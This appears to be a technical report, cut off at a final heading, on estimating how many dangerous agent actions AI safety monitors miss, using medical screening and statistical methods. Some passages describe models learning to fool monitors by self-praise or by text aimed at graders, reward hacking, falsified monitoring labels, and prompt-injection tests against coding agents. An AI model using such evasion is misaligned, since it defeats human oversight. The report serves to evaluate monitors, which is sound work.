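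An intervention reveals only the influences that the testers thought to vary, and only if they affect the outcome being measured. Small effects are also hard to distinguish from noise. Suppose a model guesses among four answers, a hint has no effect on it, and the testers run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. By chance, the model will give the hinted answer more often with the hint on over 40% of the questions, by an average of about 10 percentage points. If the testers kept those questions and scored the monitor on the same runs, they would penalise it for missing an influence that didn't exist. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies OpenAI's published tests to a newer model, avoids this by choosing the questions with one set of responses and scoring the monitor on another.

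### Cancers that appear between screenings

Breast cancer screening programs can identify cancers they missed by tracking which women are diagnosed later. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define interval cancers as those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last round. The women have usually noticed symptoms, and a biopsy confirms the disease, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on what anyone saw in the original mammogram.

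MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The researchers used interval cancers to check the results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises the trial's results.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
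| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all the cancers in the first two rows. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the result still showed that AI-supported reading was not inferior by the trial's margin. Because assignment was random, any undercounting should affect both groups about equally. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths, so it could not rule out that some of the extra cancers found at screening would never have caused harm.

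Interval cancers can also show whether a new version of a monitor does better on cases the old process missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a system that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. Among cancers found at screening, the share given the top score rose from 87.1% with the older version to 93.5% with the newer one. Among interval cancers, it was 45.0% with the older version and 44.5% with the newer one. A benchmark made only of cancers found at screening would have shown a clear improvement, even though the newer version did no better on the cancers that screening had missed.

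Some interval cancers were not visible when the woman was screened, so no reader could have caught them. *Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes* covers a programme that found 5,307 cancers at screening and had 1,653 interval cancers. Radiologists went back to the mammograms for 1,012 of the interval cancers. They judged that 235 were misses and that 174 had shown only minimal signs. The other 603 were new since the screening or did not show up on mammograms. Applying these proportions to all 1,653 interval cancers gives three different figures for the programme's recall:

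| What counts as a miss | Estimated misses | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Every interval cancer | 1,653 | 76% |
| Clear misses and minimal signs | 668 | 89% |
| Clear misses only | 384 | 93% |

The biopsy establishes that a woman has cancer, but human reviewers still have to decide whether screening should have caught it, and their method can affect the answer. In the review described in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, three radiologists knew where each cancer had later appeared, which makes faint signs easier to see. In an Italian study summarised in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, the reviewers saw the old mammograms mixed with normal ones and were not told which were which. They classified 22% of interval cancers as missed.

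Counting missed cases too early also inflates recall. In the programme with 1,653 interval cancers, doctors diagnosed only 29% of them within a year of the screening. An analyst who stopped counting after that year would have known of 484 and calculated a recall of 92% instead of 76%.

### Incidents, victims, rivals and old records

The nearest equivalent for AI monitors is an incident log, in which a company records harm discovered after a monitor allowed the action that caused it. A deleted database is good evidence that something went wrong, whatever the monitor's verdict was. Reports from victims can add cases that the company's staff would never see, such as private data appearing on another company's website. Both sources can reveal kinds of danger that nobody thought to plant as test cases.

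Incident reports are much less reliable for counting misses. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions in a month, and a monitor blocks 900 and allows 100. Somebody eventually notices the damage from 50 of the allowed actions, and 20 of those 50 lead to a report. Half of the reports arrive within six months, so a count made then would include only 10 of the 100 misses.

| | Known misses | Apparent recall |
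|---|---|---|
| After six months | 10 | 98.9% |
| After all reports have arrived | 20 | 97.8% |
| All misses | 100 | 90.0% |

Waiting gives late reports time to arrive, but some incidents are never reported. Reporting delays also favour the newer monitor, because its misses have had less time to surface, so a company should compare two monitors over follow-up periods of equal length. Even then, a change in reporting could look like a change in safety, for instance if publicity about one incident prompted other victims to come forward.

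Under-reporting is also systematic. People notice a missing database sooner than a copied one, and victims may not know that an AI agent was involved. The monitor, the user and the victim can therefore all miss damage that leaves no visible trace. Researchers can use an incident log to establish that a monitor has a blind spot, but an empty log is weak evidence that it has none.

A rival developer can provide another check, as when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models in 2025. A rival brings different test cases and has little reason to overlook failures. It can find examples of misconduct, but without access to the developer's internal records it can't count what the developer's monitors missed in real use. If the rival uses language models to grade the results, they may also make some of the same errors as the developer's own graders.

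In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies of misconduct by models from several developers. In one, the models falsified labels used for AI monitoring. Such falsification could corrupt a benchmark's ground truth, so a developer that uses a model to label its benchmark would want to test for it.

Companies can also keep old transcripts and have a newer monitor read the sessions that an older one cleared. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) show how to make this informative in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* They had an AI system read the earlier mammograms of 429 women who later developed interval cancers. Two radiologists checked whether the system had marked the right place, because a high score for a harmless spot would not mean it had found the tumour.

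Lång and colleagues already knew from later diagnoses that every woman had cancer. A company that runs a new monitor over all its old transcripts has no such information. People can confirm that the old monitor missed sessions the new one flags, but the sessions both monitors miss stay hidden. The company would come closer to the medical design by starting from confirmed incidents. It would find the session behind each incident, run the new monitor on it, and check whether the monitor flagged the harmful action or something irrelevant.

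### When people disagree about the true label

For some targets, no independent test can settle the correct label. Suppose an agent adds a security flaw to a program. If the agent describes the flaw in its reasoning as a chance to escape its restrictions, most people would call this sabotage. Without that statement, the same code could be an honest mistake, and reviewers may reasonably disagree about what the agent intended. Testers who make the case harder by removing clues to the agent's intent also make the correct label less certain.

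Training a model to commit sabotage doesn't establish whether each of its actions is sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues knew which models they had trained this way, but a bad edit by one of those models could still have been an ordinary error. When they had a model look for subtle flaws that might indicate sabotage, it found some in the benign models' work too.

Guan and colleagues had similar trouble with their tests of agents' misconduct. Outside one group of tests, the only misses they found seemed to result from wrong labels, often because the definition of misconduct was ambiguous. Their monitors also flagged many agents that had tried and failed to commit sabotage. These attempts were labeled harmless, so the monitors appeared to raise false alarms. The researchers removed some of these cases, which makes the scores easier to interpret, but a company would probably want its monitor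 to catch failed attempts too.

It helps to label something observable, such as whether the agent deleted a file or told the user about a failure. When the question is about intent, testers can report how much the disputed cases change the result. Suppose reviewers agree that 60 transcripts show deliberate misconduct and disagree about another 20. A monitor flags 54 of the 60 and 4 of the 20. Its recall is 90% if none of the disputed cases count as misconduct and 72.5% if they all do. Settling each dispute by majority vote would produce a single figure and hide this range.

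### How a held-out monitor loses its independence

A monitor can also lose its independence during training. Developers may penalise a model whenever one monitor flags its output as suspicious, while holding out another monitor to check the result. The check works only if the model doesn't also learn to get past the held-out monitor.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on programming tasks where it could cheat by writing code that merely passed a visible test. They penalised answers that either a language-model monitor or an activation probe rated as suspicious, and tracked how well the other monitors could still tell cheating from honest work. Training against a probe made the language-model monitors worse, and training against weak language-model monitors made the probes worse. The strongest monitor was hard to fool, and training against it tended to improve the others. The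 experiments covered one model and one kind of task, with few runs, so they show that training against one monitor can make others worse, but not how common this is.

In one run, the model learned to fool a weak monitor by praising its own code hundreds of times. It also praised its honest solutions this way, so a stronger, held-out monitor gave higher suspicion scores to honest and cheating solutions alike. The probability that this monitor scored a randomly chosen cheating answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one fell from 99.6% before training to 81% afterwards.

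Sometimes the held-out monitor can still distinguish cheating from honest work, but its threshold is out of date. Suppose it flags scores above 5, and training lowers the score for cheating from 9 to 4 and the score for honest work from 2 to 1. Recall falls from 100% to zero, but lowering the threshold to 3 would restore it. The developers need fresh cases with known labels to discover this, because the monitor's flags alone would suggest that the model had stopped cheating.

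OpenAI has seen signs of a similar effect in its own training. Guan and colleagues report a small number of cases in which text in an agent's final response fooled their monitors. The text seemed intended for the model that scored the agent's answers during training. They also deliberately rewarded one model for avoiding three topics in its reasoning. Monitoring became less effective in only one of their 13 evaluations, so a narrower set could easily have missed the change.

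Planted cases can lose their independence through reuse. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its inserted images each year, and the hit rate on these images rose over four years. The screeners may have become more skilled or more familiar with the images, and the data can't separate these explanations. Engineers create the same uncertainty when they keep adjusting a monitor until it passes the same planted cases.

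Checking a held-out monitor during training can reveal such a problem earlier, but using the results to choose between models weakens the check. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model, all of which cheat on about 10% of tasks. The held-out monitor catches the cheating in 19 versions but not in the twentieth. If the company releases the version with the fewest flags, it will release the twentieth.

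## Estimating what every method missed

Planted cases and incident reports cover only some kinds of danger, so a company may have several imperfect methods and nothing to check them against. Statisticians can still use the overlap between the methods' catches, or a small set of trusted labels, to estimate how many dangerous cases every method missed. Each estimate depends on an assumption about the methods' errors.

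### Capture-recapture

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many animals live in an area. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, tag them and put them back. Later they catch 80 fish and find tags on 20. A quarter of the second catch has tags, so the 100 tagged fish are probably about a quarter of the lake's fish, which puts the total at about 400.

The same reasoning applies to two searches for dangerous cases. If search A finds n₁ cases, search B finds n₂ and both find m, then B found a share m/n₁ of A's cases. If B is equally good at finding the cases that A missed, m/n₁ is also B's recall, and dividing B's finds by its recall gives the total:

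estimated total = n₁n₂ / m

estimated shared misses = (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Several inspectors read the same document, and the overlap between the faults they find is used to estimate how many remain. These estimates are usually too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared them with data from real inspections and found that, with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute the errors to assumptions that software inspections don't fully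 meet, and propose using past experience to adjust the estimate.

Two searches can violate the assumption without influencing each other, because some dangers are easier for both to find. Suppose there are 100 obvious dangers and 100 subtle ones, and each search finds 90% of the obvious dangers and 10% of the subtle ones. Each search finds 100 dangers in total, and they have about 82 in common. The formula gives 100 × 100 / 82, or about 122 dangers, but there are actually 200.

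False alarms can instead make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, describes a case where one list is complete and correct and the other contains errors. If 75% of the entries on the faulty list are real, the estimated total is a third too high. A company should therefore have people confirm each monitor's flags before applying the formula.

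### Capture-recapture on the planted commands

The method can be checked against a known total in Anthropic's study with 1,053 paid testers. The testers blocked 143 of the planted commands, and auto mode blocked 937, including 137 that the testers also blocked. These three numbers alone give an estimate of 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978 dangerous commands. This calculation is this report's, not Anthropic's.

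| | Capture-recapture estimate | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | 978 | 1,053 |
| Commands that both missed | 35 | 110 |
| Auto mode's recall | 95.8% | 89.0% |
| Testers' recall | 14.6% | 13.6% |

The estimated total is only 7% too low, but the estimate accounts for fewer than a third of the cases that every method missed. The usual 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 947 to 1,008, so it excludes the true total.

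The shortfall arises because auto mode and the testers tend to miss the same commands. The testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. Capture-recapture assumes these two shares are equal. Its estimate of auto mode's recall is 95.8%, the same as when auto mode was scored against the testers' verdicts, because both calculations assume that auto mode catches the same share of all dangerous commands as of those the testers caught.

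A company that suspects such a relationship can put it into the formula:

shared misses = k × (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both

Here k is the odds ratio, which is 1 if the errors are unrelated and greater than 1 if the two searches tend to catch and miss the same cases. For the planted commands, k = 1 gives 35 shared misses, k = 2 gives 70 and k = 5 gives 175. The true k was about 3.1. In live use, nobody can calculate k from the two searches, because it depends on the cases that neither found. The company could estimate k from planted cases, if these resemble real ones, or report the estimated number of shared misses for a range of k. If it is confident only that k is at least 1, it can treat the ordinary estimate as an approximate minimum.

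### Actions that no log recorded

The method can work well if the two searches fail for different reasons. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this on records of what AI agents did. The missing actions were ordinary, not dangerous, but the true number was known.

Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down and restarting the programs that forwarded two logs, one from the agent's side and one from the server's. A third record, the final state of the environment (such as changed files or sent messages), doesn't depend on the logs but cannot show an action that a later one undid. Each run contained 316 to 353 actions, and on average about 7% of them appeared in none of the three records.

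| Records compared | Runs in which the 95% interval contained the true number |
|---|---|
| Either log, against the final state | 269 of 277 |
| One log against the other | 10 of 277 |

Comparing only the two logs failed because they lost entries at the same time. The estimate was 54 actions too low on average, yet the typical interval was less than four actions wide. Theodoro excluded 23 of the 300 planned runs from the good result in the top row, mostly for timing faults. If those runs count as failures, the success rate is 269 of 300, which is no longer enough to establish that the true rate is at least 90%.

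In simulations of losses on other sessions, the intervals contained the true number only 18.7% of the time when the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. Yet the intervals were hardly any wider than before. Theodoro concludes that engineers must check the assumption by examining how the records are produced, because the failure isn't visible in the estimate itself. For safety monitors, the results are another reason to choose a comparator that relies on different evidence.

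### Latent class models

Capture-recapture needs people to remove the false alarms. A latent class model estimates both false alarms and misses from the monitors' verdicts alone. The latent, or hidden, classes are the dangerous and the harmless cases.

The data are the number of cases with each pattern of verdicts. The unknowns are the share of dangerous cases, d, and each monitor's recall and false-alarm rate. If errors are independent within each class, the expected share of cases that monitors 1 and 2 flag but monitor 3 lets through is:

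d × r₁r₂(1 − r₃) + (1 − d) × f₁f₂(1 − f₃)

Every other pattern has a similar formula. A computer then looks for the values of d, r and f that make the observed counts most likely.

Two monitors and one set of cases are not enough. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, both monitors flag 72, only A flags 8, only B flags 18 and neither flags 902. At least two explanations fit these counts:

| | Monitors that miss dangers | Monitors that raise false alarms |
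|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases | 100 | About 72 |
| A's recall | 80% | 100% |
| B's recall | 90% | 100% |
| A's false-alarm rate | 0% | 0.9% |
| B's false-alarm rate | 0% | 2.0% |

The cases that only one monitor flags could all be dangers that the other missed, or all false alarms. The data can't determine how many are real dangers, because four counts with a fixed total provide only three independent numbers, and there are five unknowns.

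The statisticians Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that a second population can solve the problem. Suppose the same monitors check another 1,000 cases, many more of them dangerous, and A alone flags 40. With a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, A would wrongly flag at most about 9 of these cases, so the right-hand explanation fails. The two populations provide six independent numbers for six unknowns, which are the share of dangerous cases in each population and the monitors' four error rates, which stay the same in both.

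That last assumption is doubtful for AI monitors. A company might combine ordinary traffic with red-teaming traffic, but a monitor that catches 90% of the red-teamers' attacks may catch far fewer of the mistakes an agent makes by itself.

A third monitor can replace the second population, since three monitors in one population provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. If the monitors' errors may be related, the model has more unknowns, and Asselineau and colleagues put the minimum at four tests. Their campylobacter study used five, three of which were similar immune-based methods. A model with independent errors clearly did not fit the data, and one that let those three tests share errors fitted better. Even with 623 patients, 84% were negative on all five tests and only 17 of the 32 possible patterns occurred, which made the usual checks of fit unreliable. Dangerous agent actions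 are much rarer than infections among hospital patients with stomach illness, so a company would need far more cases.

### When several tests make the same errors

In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated what happens when a latent class model ignores related errors between tests. They generated 1,000 datasets, each with five tests on 500 people, about half of them infected. Four tests tended to miss the same infected people. The fifth, modelled on bacterial culture, erred independently and wrongly flagged only 1% of healthy people.

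| Analysis | How often the 95% interval contained culture's true specificity |
|---|---|
| Treats culture as perfect | 0% |
| Assumes that all five tests err independently | 8.3% |
| Allows related errors among infected people | 96.9% |

The independence assumption did the most harm to the estimated accuracy of culture, the only test that was independent of the others. When the four related tests all miss an infected person and culture catches the infection, the model tends to classify the person as uninfected and count culture's result as a false alarm. Similarly, if four language-model monitors all miss the same cases, the model could count a better monitor's correct detections as false alarms.

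Treating culture as perfect was even worse than assuming independence, and it also made the other four tests' specificity look 10 to 20 points too low. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for related errors even when researchers are unsure whether there are any, because this reduces precision only slightly.

It is difficult to choose which relationships between errors to allow. When Keddie and colleagues reanalysed data from 320 patients in Thailand with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection, the estimated sensitivity of culture ranged from 60% to 74% depending on the model. Checking how well the models fit the data can rule out some of them but may not identify the right one. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of 209 articles, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) note that models with different assumptions about related errors can all fit well and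 still give different estimates of accuracy.

### Removing a monitor's own finds from the answer key

Some benchmarks build their answer key by combining what several systems find. For example, researchers who evaluate search engines often collect the top results from many engines, have people judge those documents, and count every other document as irrelevant. An engine that contributed results has an advantage over a new one, because the answer key includes relevant documents that only it found, while relevant documents that only the new engine finds count as mistakes.

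Researchers can measure this advantage with a removal test. They delete the documents that only one engine found, score that engine again, and see how far its score falls. The lower score approximates what the engine would have scored if it had not contributed to the benchmark.

Suppose monitors A, B and C flag cases for a safety benchmark, and people confirm that 100 of the flagged cases are dangerous. A caught 70 of these, including 20 that B and C both missed. Monitor D, which did not contribute flags, catches 63 of the 100, including 9 of the 20 that only A caught.

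| | All 100 cases | Without A's 20 unique finds |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 70 (70%) | 50 of 80 (62.5%) |
| Monitor D | 63 (63%) | 54 of 80 (67.5%) |

A scores higher than D on the full answer key but lower on the reduced one. The reduced key gives the fairer comparison, because neither monitor was used to build it, but it covers only dangers that B or C can find. If A specialises in a real and important kind of danger, the reduced key understates A's value.

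The removal test only works if several methods contributed to the reference set. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for finding security flaws in code, a scanner called Snyk Code defines the reference set and therefore scores 100% for every type of flaw. Because Snyk Code was the only contributor, removing its unique finds would leave the original reference set empty.

The planted commands show how much bias the test can detect. An answer key containing every command that the testers or auto mode blocked would have 943 entries, and auto mode's recall would be 99.4%. Without auto mode's 800 unique catches, its recall would be 137 / 143, or 95.8%. This drop of 3.6 points shows only part of the bias, because auto mode's true recall is 89.0%. The remaining error comes from the 110 commands that both the testers and auto mode missed, which are absent from the answer key before and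 after the removal.

A company could avoid the advantage from the start by scoring each monitor only against confirmed cases that the other monitors found. Medical researchers similarly leave the test under evaluation out of a combined reference standard.

### Correcting a judge's labels

If people can label a small random sample, a company can use those labels to correct a much larger set labelled by a language-model judge. Suppose a judge marks 30% of 10,000 replies from a red-teaming run as harmful. People then label a random 400 of the 10,000.

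| | People say harmful | People say harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says harmful | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Judge says harmless | 10 | 270 | 280 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The Rogan and Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical tests, uses the judge's two error rates. Let θ be the true share of harmful replies, r the judge's recall and f its false-alarm rate. The judge marks a share p = θr + (1 − θ)f as harmful, and solving for θ gives:

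θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

In the sample, r is 90% and f is 10%, so θ is (30 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 25%.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average directly:

θ = judge's average on the large set + (people's average − judge's average) on the sample

This gives 30% + (25% − 30%), which is also 25%.

Both methods are more precise than using the 400 human labels alone, which gives 25% with a margin of error of about 4.2 percentage points. The Rogan and Gladen correction reduces the margin to about 3.8 points, and prediction-powered inference reduces it to about 3.2. Reaching 3.2 points with human labels alone would take about 700 of them. PPI++, a newer version of prediction-powered inference, gives the judge less weight when it is less accurate.

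An inaccurate judge may not be worth using. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. None was accurate enough for the Rogan and Gladen correction to give a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. In simulations, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, while intervals calculated from the judge's raw labels almost never did.

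### Reusing human labels

Developers may want to reuse the same human labels for another attack or model. Suppose the judge marks 50% of the replies in a second red-teaming run as harmful, and nobody labels a new sample. If the judge's error rates are unchanged, the Rogan and Gladen correction gives (50 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 50%, which is correct. Prediction-powered inference would again subtract 5 points and give 45%, because it assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both runs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends the Rogan and Gladen correction for this reason.

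However, a new attack may also change the judge's error rates. If half the replies are harmful but the judge now catches only 70% of them, it marks 40% of all replies as harmful. The correction then gives 37.5%, which is further from the true 50% than the raw figure. The red-teaming study *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varies with the attack and the target model.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a real example of a correction that made an estimate worse. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and Mistral Large judged whether their answers were correct. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

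| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw labels | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan and Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan and Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The gap between the rates at which it accepted right and wrong answers (r − f in the formula) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The Rogan and Gladen correction divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Estimating the rates separately removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but exaggerated its lead.

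Fiedler advises measuring the gap for each model before trusting a corrected comparison, and weakening the conclusion if the gap is small or differs between models. For red-teaming, this means labelling a fresh random sample for each attack and target model, at least until there is evidence that the judge's error rates are stable.

### Four estimates that agree and are wrong

All of these calculations can fail if every monitor has the same blind spot. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous cases, and 200 are of a kind that neither monitors A, B and C nor the human reviewers ever recognise. On the other 800, the monitors err independently, A catches 80%, and there are no false alarms. A therefore catches 640 of the 1,000 cases, a true recall of 64%.

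| Method | What it assumes | Estimate of A's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture with A and B | A is as likely to catch the cases B missed as those B caught | 80% |
| Latent class model with A, B and C | The monitors err independently within the dangerous cases and within the harmless ones | 80% |
| Removal test, scoring A on B's and C's finds | The dangers B and C find are typical of all dangers | 80% |
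| Judge's labels corrected with a random human sample | The human labels are correct | 80% |

The estimates agree exactly because each one leaves out the same 200 cases. The latent class model would also fit perfectly, because 800 dangerous cases with independent errors would produce the same data.

The advantage of the human sample is that it already contains some of the 200 cases, wrongly labelled as harmless. If the reviewers received evidence that the monitors lacked, such as a record of what had changed on the server, they could relabel those cases, and the corrected estimate would be about 64%. The other three calculations use only what the monitors flagged, so to correct them the company would need to add a method that can detect the kind of danger the monitors missed.

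## One permission checker measured on test cases of different origin

Published miss rates for auto mode range from 6% to 81%. Anthropic has reported results on four sets of dangerous cases, one of them written by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Outside researchers have published two more results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a benchmark of deliberately vague requests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer products on the same tasks seven months later.

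| Origin of the dangerous cases | Who decided they were dangerous | Number | Miss rate (95% interval) | Published | Checker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sessions of Anthropic employees | Employees who refused the action, or people who flagged it later | 52 | 17% (9–30%) | March 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 |
| Synthetic data leaks | Anthropic, by generating them | 1,000 | 5.7% (4–7%) | March 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 |
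| Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Apollo Research, by writing them | Not given | 12%, then 7% | August 2026 | Not given |
| Commands planted in a study of paid testers | The study's designers | 1,053 | 11% (9–13%) | August 2026 | Not given |
| AmPermBench | Claude Opus, using a fixed answer key | 142 | 81% (74–87%) | April 2026 | Probably Sonnet 4.6 |
| AmPermBench tasks, run again | A program, using the benchmark's answer key | 24 | 54% (35–72%) | November 2026 | Sonnet 5 |

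Ji and colleagues calculated the interval for AmPermBench. The others are Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions, and treat every case as independent.

### The 52 actions that people noticed

The 52 overeager actions are the only cases in the table that agents attempted in ordinary work. The set is small because each case requires Claude to try something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice and record it. A 17% miss rate is nine misses, too few to distinguish a true rate of 10% from one of 25%. The classifier's first stage alone missed 6.6%, but 6.6% of 52 is not a whole number, so the published rates may be averages over several runs.

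The actions are real, but their labels come partly from the method that auto mode replaces. If an employee approved a dangerous action and nobody noticed afterwards, that action isn't in the set. The measured miss rate is therefore too low if auto mode tends to miss the same actions that people miss, as it did in the planted-command study.

Anthropic also used its overeager test set to design the checker. Giving the classifier the agent's explanations and the tool output made it perform worse on this set. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic kept the user's messages in the input. Because these cases helped shape the design, the checker's score on them is probably somewhat inflated.

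The miss rate also depends on how willing the company is to interrupt users. Adding the second stage raised the miss rate on the 52 actions from 6.6% to 17% but cut the false alarm rate on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%.

### Synthetic leaks and Apollo's attacks

In the 1,000 synthetic cases, an agent tries to send sensitive data somewhere it should not go. Anthropic ran the same checker on these cases and on the 52 real actions. The two confidence intervals don't overlap, so the gap between 5.7% and 17% almost certainly comes from differences between the cases.

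The synthetic and real cases also differ in the kind of harm, so the results don't show that synthetic cases are easier. Sending secrets to an unknown destination looks wrong under almost any instructions. Many overeager actions are wrong only because the user didn't authorise them, and misjudging consent was the classifier's main weakness. Testing the same classifier on synthetic overeager actions would separate the effect of a case's origin from the effect of the kind of harm.

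Apollo measured the effect of changing the checker. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then gave the checker more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo retested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

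The fall from 12% to 7% covers both these unseen attacks and the ones Anthropic had worked on. If the old version missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 8% of them, which is half of the attacks the old version missed plus 2% of those it caught. Most of the improvement would carry over to new attacks of the same kind. Anthropic cautions that Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in real traffic.

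### Prompt injections against the whole system

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This figure doesn't belong in the table of miss rates because the test measures the agent, the filter on incoming content and the classifier together. An attack fails if the agent ignores it, the filter exposes it, or the classifier blocks the resulting action.

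With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would produce no successes about half the time. Because so few attacks would succeed without the classifier, the result is compatible with nearly any miss rate.

The result is also weaker evidence about the whole system than 720 attempts would suggest. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.4% if all the attempts are independent. If the ten runs of a scenario always end the same way, there are effectively only 72 independent attempts and the limit is about 4%. Neither limit covers other kinds of attack. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an outside researcher reported successful injections against auto mode in very small samples in late August.

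The same test is more informative about Codex, because more attacks got past its agent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. Auto-review may not explain the whole drop, though, since Full Access also removes the sandbox.

### AmPermBench

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, and deleting old code branches or stored files. They varied how explicit each request was, how many items it covered, and how much was at stake. For each task, an answer key lists the items the user has authorised the agent to change.

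Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks in simulated environments and attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus compared each action with the answer key.

| | Unsafe actions | Allowed | Safe actions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier checked the action | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 (0%) |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

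The 81% therefore describes auto mode as a whole, and the 70% describes its classifier. File edits skip the classifier because users can review them through version control. In 49 of the 51 unsafe edits, the agent was supposed to delete stored files but instead changed the file where the simulation kept its records. Real storage services don't normally keep their records in a project file, so this part of the result may not apply to them, but it would matter more in projects whose files control live infrastructure.

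The top row is more surprising. The classifier blocked about 30% of the unsafe actions it checked and 32% of the safe ones, so it did no better than blocking at random. When the stakes were higher, auto mode blocked more of both kinds.

Claude Opus, which labelled the actions, seems to have made few mistakes that matter. A person independently labelled 50 of the actions and agreed with it on 44. Reversing all six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%. But the person used the same answer key, so the comparison could not reveal a fault in the key.

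Ji and colleagues call the answer key "not subjective" because it applies fixed rules about ticket numbers, owners and environments. But applying a rule mechanically doesn't show that the user's request implied it. In one variation, the request changes from "my" stale jobs to "the" stale jobs, yet under the key the agent may still cancel only the user's own.

### Three checkers and an executable answer key

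Yang and colleagues replaced the labelling model with a program that marks an action as out of scope if any target named in the command is missing from the permitted set. They tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and recorded every action each agent submitted to its checker.

| Product | Checker model | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
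|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | Qwen 3.7 Max | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

These rates can't be used to rank the checkers, because each one judged a different agent's actions. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones, which is similar to the April result for auto mode.

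The similarity between the two studies' results is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both studies used the same 128 tasks and the same permitted targets. A program can't misread the answer key as a language model might, but if the key itself is unreasonable, both studies are wrong in the same way.

### Rules that nobody had stated

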